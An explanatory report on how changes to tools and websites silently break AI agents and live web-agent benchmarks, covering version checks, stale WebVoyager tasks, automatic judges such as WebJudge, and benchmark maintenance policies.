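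A model can keep writing well-formed calls after a tool's behavior changes. The name-only GitHub call, for example, is valid under both versions, so a schema check would pass it. The 91.2% detection rate for renamed parameters also depends on the service rejecting the old name, as it did in Kraishan's experiment. If a service ignores unknown fields instead, the agent gets no error, just as when it receives a plausible wrong value.

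### Version identifiers, state checks and contract tests

A version identifier could catch the mismatch before a call runs. The client would attach the server version that the model's tool list came from, and the server would refuse the call if it was running a different one. Ordinary MCP calls don't include this version. The protocol's version number identifies the edition of MCP, not the release of the tool. Comparing the old and new tool definitions is a weaker check that would miss the Git and DBHub changes.

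Even an exact release number may not reflect a change in a setting, a feature switch or another service the tool relies on, so Kim and Kang include these in a server's identity. An identifier also doesn't show whether a change matters for a particular call, so a client that refuses calls whenever the identifier doesn't match will block many harmless ones.

An agent can check the resulting state after a call. For example, after creating project-x, it could read the repository's settings and find that the repository is public. This works whether or not anyone announced a change, but by then someone may already have copied the files. The agent can also repeat its original misunderstanding when it checks. If the restaurant's service also uses the new meaning of `time` in its replies, the agent reads the booking back, finds 19:30 and concludes that the booking is correct.

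State checks also miss wrong values that the agent only reads and passes on. In Kraishan's experiment, agents that received a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. The state therefore gave almost no sign of the fault, even when the agent had reported a wrong number to the user. Because fault-free runs often ended in different states, an unexpected state is also weak evidence of a fault.

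A contract test sends a fixed request and checks that the service still does what its users rely on. Every night, an operator could create a repository in a test account without the `private` field and check that the repository is private. This would catch a changed default even if the tool's definition stayed the same. It would miss a rollback that begins and ends between tests, and it might miss a mixture of old and new servers if it reached a new one. It also covers only the requests someone thought to include, which is why one well-chosen input made such a difference in Chen and colleagues' study.

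The expected results should come from the old version where possible. When Chen and colleagues had models generate them instead, the tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 49% of Qwen3.6's. The researchers could rerun the old software whenever they needed its output. An operator who depends on another company's service often can't, and so has to save the old results before the update.

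Setting optional values explicitly prevents some of these failures and takes little effort. A call with `"private": true` requested a private repository on both GitHub versions. But this works only if the model has information about the option, and it wouldn't have helped with the Git or DBHub calls, where identical arguments had different effects. When Kim and Kang prompted the model to fill in such fields, nine of 16 completed calls still ran on a different release from the one whose schema the model had read.

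## How live benchmarks are kept valid

The maintainers of a live benchmark have to check hundreds of tasks for changes to websites they don't control, and decide how to score agents in the meantime. These decisions can change a score by more than the gap between two competing agents.

### What stale tasks do to a score

Suppose an agent can complete 60% of the tasks that are still possible, but 12% of the tasks in the set are impossible, the share that Pan and colleagues found in their audit of Mind2Web tasks. If the agent fails every impossible task, its recorded score is

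0.60 × (1 − 0.12) = 52.8%.

Two agents tested on the same day would still be ranked correctly, because both scores shrink by the same factor. But an agent tested a year earlier, when every task worked, would appear 7.2 points better than an equally good agent tested now.

Removing tasks carelessly causes the opposite error. Suppose all 100 tasks in a set are possible and an agent solves 60. A tester looks through the 40 failures, wrongly decides that eight are impossible, and drops them. The score rises to 60/92, or 65.2%. Dropping eight tasks at random would have left it at 60% on average. The bias comes from searching for impossible tasks only among the failures.

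Scores from differently patched sets are not comparable, because two agents of the same ability could score 52.8% and 65.2% on what looks like the same benchmark.

In *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026), one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on a cleaned set of 536. The automatic judge had marked 17 of the 107 removed tasks as passed, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge had passed failed runs. On Online-Mind2Web, whose maintainers replace stale tasks, removing 20 of the 300 tasks raised the score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. However, the agent failed most of that benchmark, so removing 20 tasks could have raised its score to 27.5% at most.

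### WebVoyager's many versions

WebVoyager dates from 2024, and its creators have not actively maintained it, according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, two annotators checked all 643 tasks. More than 75 name fixed dates, many of which have passed, and every team using the benchmark has had to decide how to handle those tasks.

*Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) added eight months to the expired dates. This moved one search for a hotel in Bali to 1 to 4 August 2024, dates which have also passed. Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved dates by three years. Either change makes a task possible again but may also make it harder, because an agent often has to click through a calendar month by month.

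Other teams removed or rewrote tasks. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues judge that many were only difficult. Browser Use scored 89% on the other 588 tasks. On the full set, it could have scored anywhere from 81%, if it had failed all 55, to 90%, if it had solved them all. People also rechecked only the runs that the automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, so their corrections could raise the score but not lower it.

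Skyvern, another developer, removed only eight tasks but made others easier. For example, it changed a task that asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to accept one with at least 4.5 stars. An agent might have to open several pages of results to find a perfect rating. Edits like this are harder to account for than removals because they don't change the task count.

| Test | Tasks | Known changes to the set | Judged by | Score |
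|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | None | People and a model | 57% |
| Agent-E | 643 | Expired dates moved | People | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | 55 tasks removed | A model, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Eight removed, others made easier | A model | 85.8% |
| Operator, reported by OpenAI | Unknown | Some removed | Unknown | 87% |
| Operator, tested by Akkil and colleagues | 535 | Tasks rewritten, replaced and given new dates | People | 68.6% |

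New variants keep appearing. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses 590 tasks, replaces Google with Bing in every task that depended on it, and decides whether the agent succeeded by majority vote over three GPT-4o calls. *WebSight* (2025) reports 68% on a 50-task subset filtered by Skyvern, in the same table as scores from the full set. With 50 tasks, sampling error alone puts that score anywhere from about 54% to 79%.

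### The rules of Emergence WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues built a new version of the benchmark with explicit rules:

- Each task names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails.
- Dates are placeholders that a script fills in on the day of the test. The Bali search always asks for a stay from 20 to 24 days ahead, so its difficulty stays about the same.
- Tasks no longer depend on the time of day. "Open now" becomes "open at 10.00AM" in a search for locksmiths.
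- A person may help only with a CAPTCHA on a website the task needs.
- A tester may retry a run after an outside problem, such as a CAPTCHA or an outage, but not after the agent's own mistake or a bug in its program.
- People judge the runs, using written criteria for each task.

They also added harder tasks and removed ones that an agent could answer without really using a website, such as naming the world record for the men's 100 metres.

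When a task becomes impossible, Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing it and recalculating every earlier score. If an agent solved 60 of 100 tasks, and five tasks, including three it had solved, later became impossible, its revised score would be 57/95, or 60%. Recalculating requires the result of every task, so it can't be done from a leaderboard that stores only totals. Akkil and colleagues also ask testers to publish videos or full sets of screenshots so that others can check the verdicts. Scores on their own task set, however, can't be compared with older WebVoyager scores, because the set contains new and rewritten tasks that nobody had run before.

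When tested under the rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. The annotators agreed 95.9% of the time.

The 18-point gap shows that two scores reported as "WebVoyager" may not be comparable, but it doesn't measure the effect of stale tasks. The new set has harder tasks, a stricter rule about websites and different judges, and OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks from the old one. Separating these causes would require running the same agent on both sets with the same judges. Most of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which developed Agent-E, one of the agents compared.

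### Questions whose answers don't change

AssistantBench, a 2024 benchmark of 214 tasks on the open web, avoids many of these problems by asking only questions with permanent answers. Its scorer compares the words in the agent's answer with those in a stored reference answer, so it doesn't need a judge or a fixed route through a website.

Xue and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, but it excludes two large groups of tasks that people have good reason to do on live websites. The first group includes tasks whose answers change, such as finding today's price or next week's free appointments. The second includes tasks that produce no answer, such as putting an item in a basket.

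Leaving out tasks whose answers change can also hide a weakness in the systems being tested. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten search systems on a set that includes 57 tasks whose answers explicitly vary over time. Most of the systems did worse on those tasks than on the rest. Operator and the human participants, who could use live pages directly, did about as well on them or better.

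Answers that never change can also end up in a model's training data. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks asked for common facts or information that a simple search would find. The page that contains an answer can also be removed. If a museum takes down its archive of past exhibitions, an agent may have no way to look up the date of a 1998 exhibition, even though the date hasn't changed.

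### Judging screenshots instead of addresses

A scorer that looks for a particular web address or page element can fail a successful agent after a redesign. WebJudge, the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, works from screenshots instead, in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its requirements. For a restaurant search, these might be a location and a minimum rating.
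2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those at or above a threshold.
3. The model reads the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the task succeeded.

Selecting screenshots keeps the input short enough for the model while preserving evidence from the middle of the run. A judge that is given only the last screenshot may miss a filter the agent set earlier.

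When WebJudge used OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 85.7% of runs. The success rates it gave the six agents differed from the human figures by 3.8 points on average. This gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement rate because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For Operator, WebJudge's verdicts differed from the human ones on about 49 of 300 runs. Operator's two success rates imply that WebJudge failed about 29 runs that people had passed and passed about 20 that people had failed, so the totals differed by only nine tasks.

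WebJudge's errors affect some agents' scores more than others. Human graders put Operator five points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7, while WebJudge put it 11 points ahead. A judge with this accuracy is useful for tracking large improvements during development, but its results can be misleading when two agents have similar scores.

It also costs more as runs get longer, because more screenshots require more model calls, and Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues trained a smaller model to select the screenshots, which reduced the paid calls to two per run and raised average agreement to 87.0%.

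WebJudge ignores the agent's final response because it may contain false claims. If a shop has removed its pickup filter and an agent correctly reports this, WebJudge would probably record a failure, because the screenshots don't show the requirement being met. Someone still has to identify tasks that site changes have made impossible.

### Checking the pages an agent cites

For research tasks, a judge can check whether the web pages an agent cites support its answer, so no one has to rewrite a reference answer when the correct answer changes. But the cited pages change too. In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues judged the same saved answers again 30 days later, and the score fell by 7.6 points.

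Gou and colleagues save every cited page before judging begins. Judgments use the saved text and screenshots, so an answer isn't penalised for a price that changed after the agent reported it. Some sites block the program that saves the pages, so a person has to save those pages by hand.

The judge breaks each answer into small yes-or-no checks, such as whether a wardrobe costs less than the budget and whether the cited page confirms it. In a sample of 720 checks, Gou and colleagues attributed seven errors to the judge, an accuracy of 99%. Someone who had helped develop the judges settled the disputed cases, so the true accuracy may be slightly lower. An average task has 34 checks, and if each had an independent 1% chance of error, more than a quarter of tasks would contain at least one wrong check, though many of these errors wouldn't change whether the task passed.

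Creating the 130 tasks and their judges took at least 1,000 hours of human labour. Gou and colleagues had to exclude answers that change very quickly, such as exchange rates, because even a page saved promptly might not match what the agent saw.

### Who checks the tasks, and how often

These scoring methods don't stop tasks from becoming impossible, so maintainers still need to find and repair stale tasks. Two recent benchmarks have published policies for this.

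For Mind2Web 2, Gou and colleagues promise to review the tasks periodically and ask users for feedback. If a website change makes a task much harder or impossible, they will update it or replace it with one of similar complexity. They expect this to happen less often than in older benchmarks, because most tasks don't require a particular site. They also plan to date leaderboard results. The policy has no set interval for reviews and no rule for archiving old versions.

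KNOWS, a benchmark in which agents research a topic and then produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation, has a more specific policy based on that one. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) list 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose reference data came from websites, and commit to checking them regularly by hand. They will run automatic checks alongside the manual ones and switch to them only if they prove consistently accurate. Every change to a task or its scorer creates a new version, and they archive earlier versions so that old results can still be interpreted.

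The manual list covers 20 of the 110 tasks. Gill and colleagues designed the tasks to avoid depending on one site or date, but if one of the other 90 goes stale, a user may have to notice and report it. Evidence from coding tasks suggests that reports alone miss many problems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, and found 28 that needed repair. Earlier audits and public reports had missed 14 of these. Users' proposed repairs also needed checking, because some only loosened the test until the visible symptom disappeared.

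Twelve of the 28 tasks had drifted after release because software packages, public APIs or web content changed. Cheaper language models were poor at identifying the drifted tasks and often disagreed about which ones they were. Buchanan and colleagues therefore rely on rerunning a known correct solution. Rerunning works less well for web tasks, where a recorded path can break while the task is still possible, so a person should check any web task whose rerun fails.

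The repaired set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. Some agents moved up to three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The largest gains came from fixing scorers that had rejected valid solutions, so most of the change probably wasn't due to drift. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that maintainers should publish numbered versions and a public record of every change.

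Replacing tasks takes a lot of time when each one needs its own scorer. Gill and colleagues estimate 9 to 18 hours of expert work per task. If 12% of the KNOWS tasks went stale, writing the 13 replacements would take roughly 120 to 230 hours.

Some benchmarks announce an expiry date or start again with a new set of tasks. WebTailBench, a set of web tasks introduced in *Fara-7B* (2025), was built to stay valid at least until the end of November 2025, with a possible refresh afterwards. Its tasks involve flights, hotels and concert tickets, and can also become invalid if a restaurant closes or a company stops hiring. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, comes in numbered sets of 300 tasks, and anyone reporting a result must name the set used. Its designers intend each new set to be harder, so a lower score on the second set wouldn't mean agents had got worse.

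### Frozen worlds or the live web

Testers can avoid the changing web by replaying recorded responses, as Kamiński and colleagues did to compare 24 models, or by building sandbox sites.

The best argument for a frozen test environment is that scores from different years stay comparable. Akkil and colleagues point out that results on the live web depend on where and when the test runs. ESPN's site, for example, may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's location. A frozen environment also lets testers change one thing at a time, as Ishmam and Marino did.

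Sandbox benchmarks also take less work to build than they used to. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 linked websites, with about four million records, in roughly a month. WebArena, the older sandbox benchmark, has five websites. A coding agent wrote the new sites, six annotators worked eight hours a week, around 200 hours in total, and the researchers did further checks. Writing and recording 369 tasks for the sites took another three months.

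The argument for testing agents on the live web is that a frozen copy contains only the changes its builders thought of. Copies also often lack the endless scrolling, elaborate date pickers, content embedded from other sites and controls drawn as graphics that real sites have. For research tasks, freezing may remove much of the difficulty. Gill and colleagues argue that choosing which pages to save also limits the sources an agent can find, when finding good sources is part of the task. They rejected the Internet Archive as a substitute because it limits the rate of requests and has broken copies of less common sites.

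Ishmam and Marino worked on both the 65 sandbox sites and KNOWS, which uses the live web. Working on both seems sensible, because a sandbox is better for finding out why an agent fails, while a live test is better for finding out whether it can do a job today.

A live benchmark exposes drift only if its maintainers keep the old versions and publish how many tasks they replaced and why. Otherwise, each new score measures performance only on the updated set of tasks.

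Running sandbox and live tests on the same dates would help to separate changes in the agent from changes in the web. Suppose a company updates its agent, and over six months its score rises from 60% to 66% on a fixed sandbox but stays at 60% on a set of live tasks that nobody repairs. The sandbox result suggests that the agent improved, so changes on the live web may have offset about six points of improvement. That estimate would hold only if the update helped equally on both sets, and someone would still have to inspect the failed live tasks to find out why each one failed.
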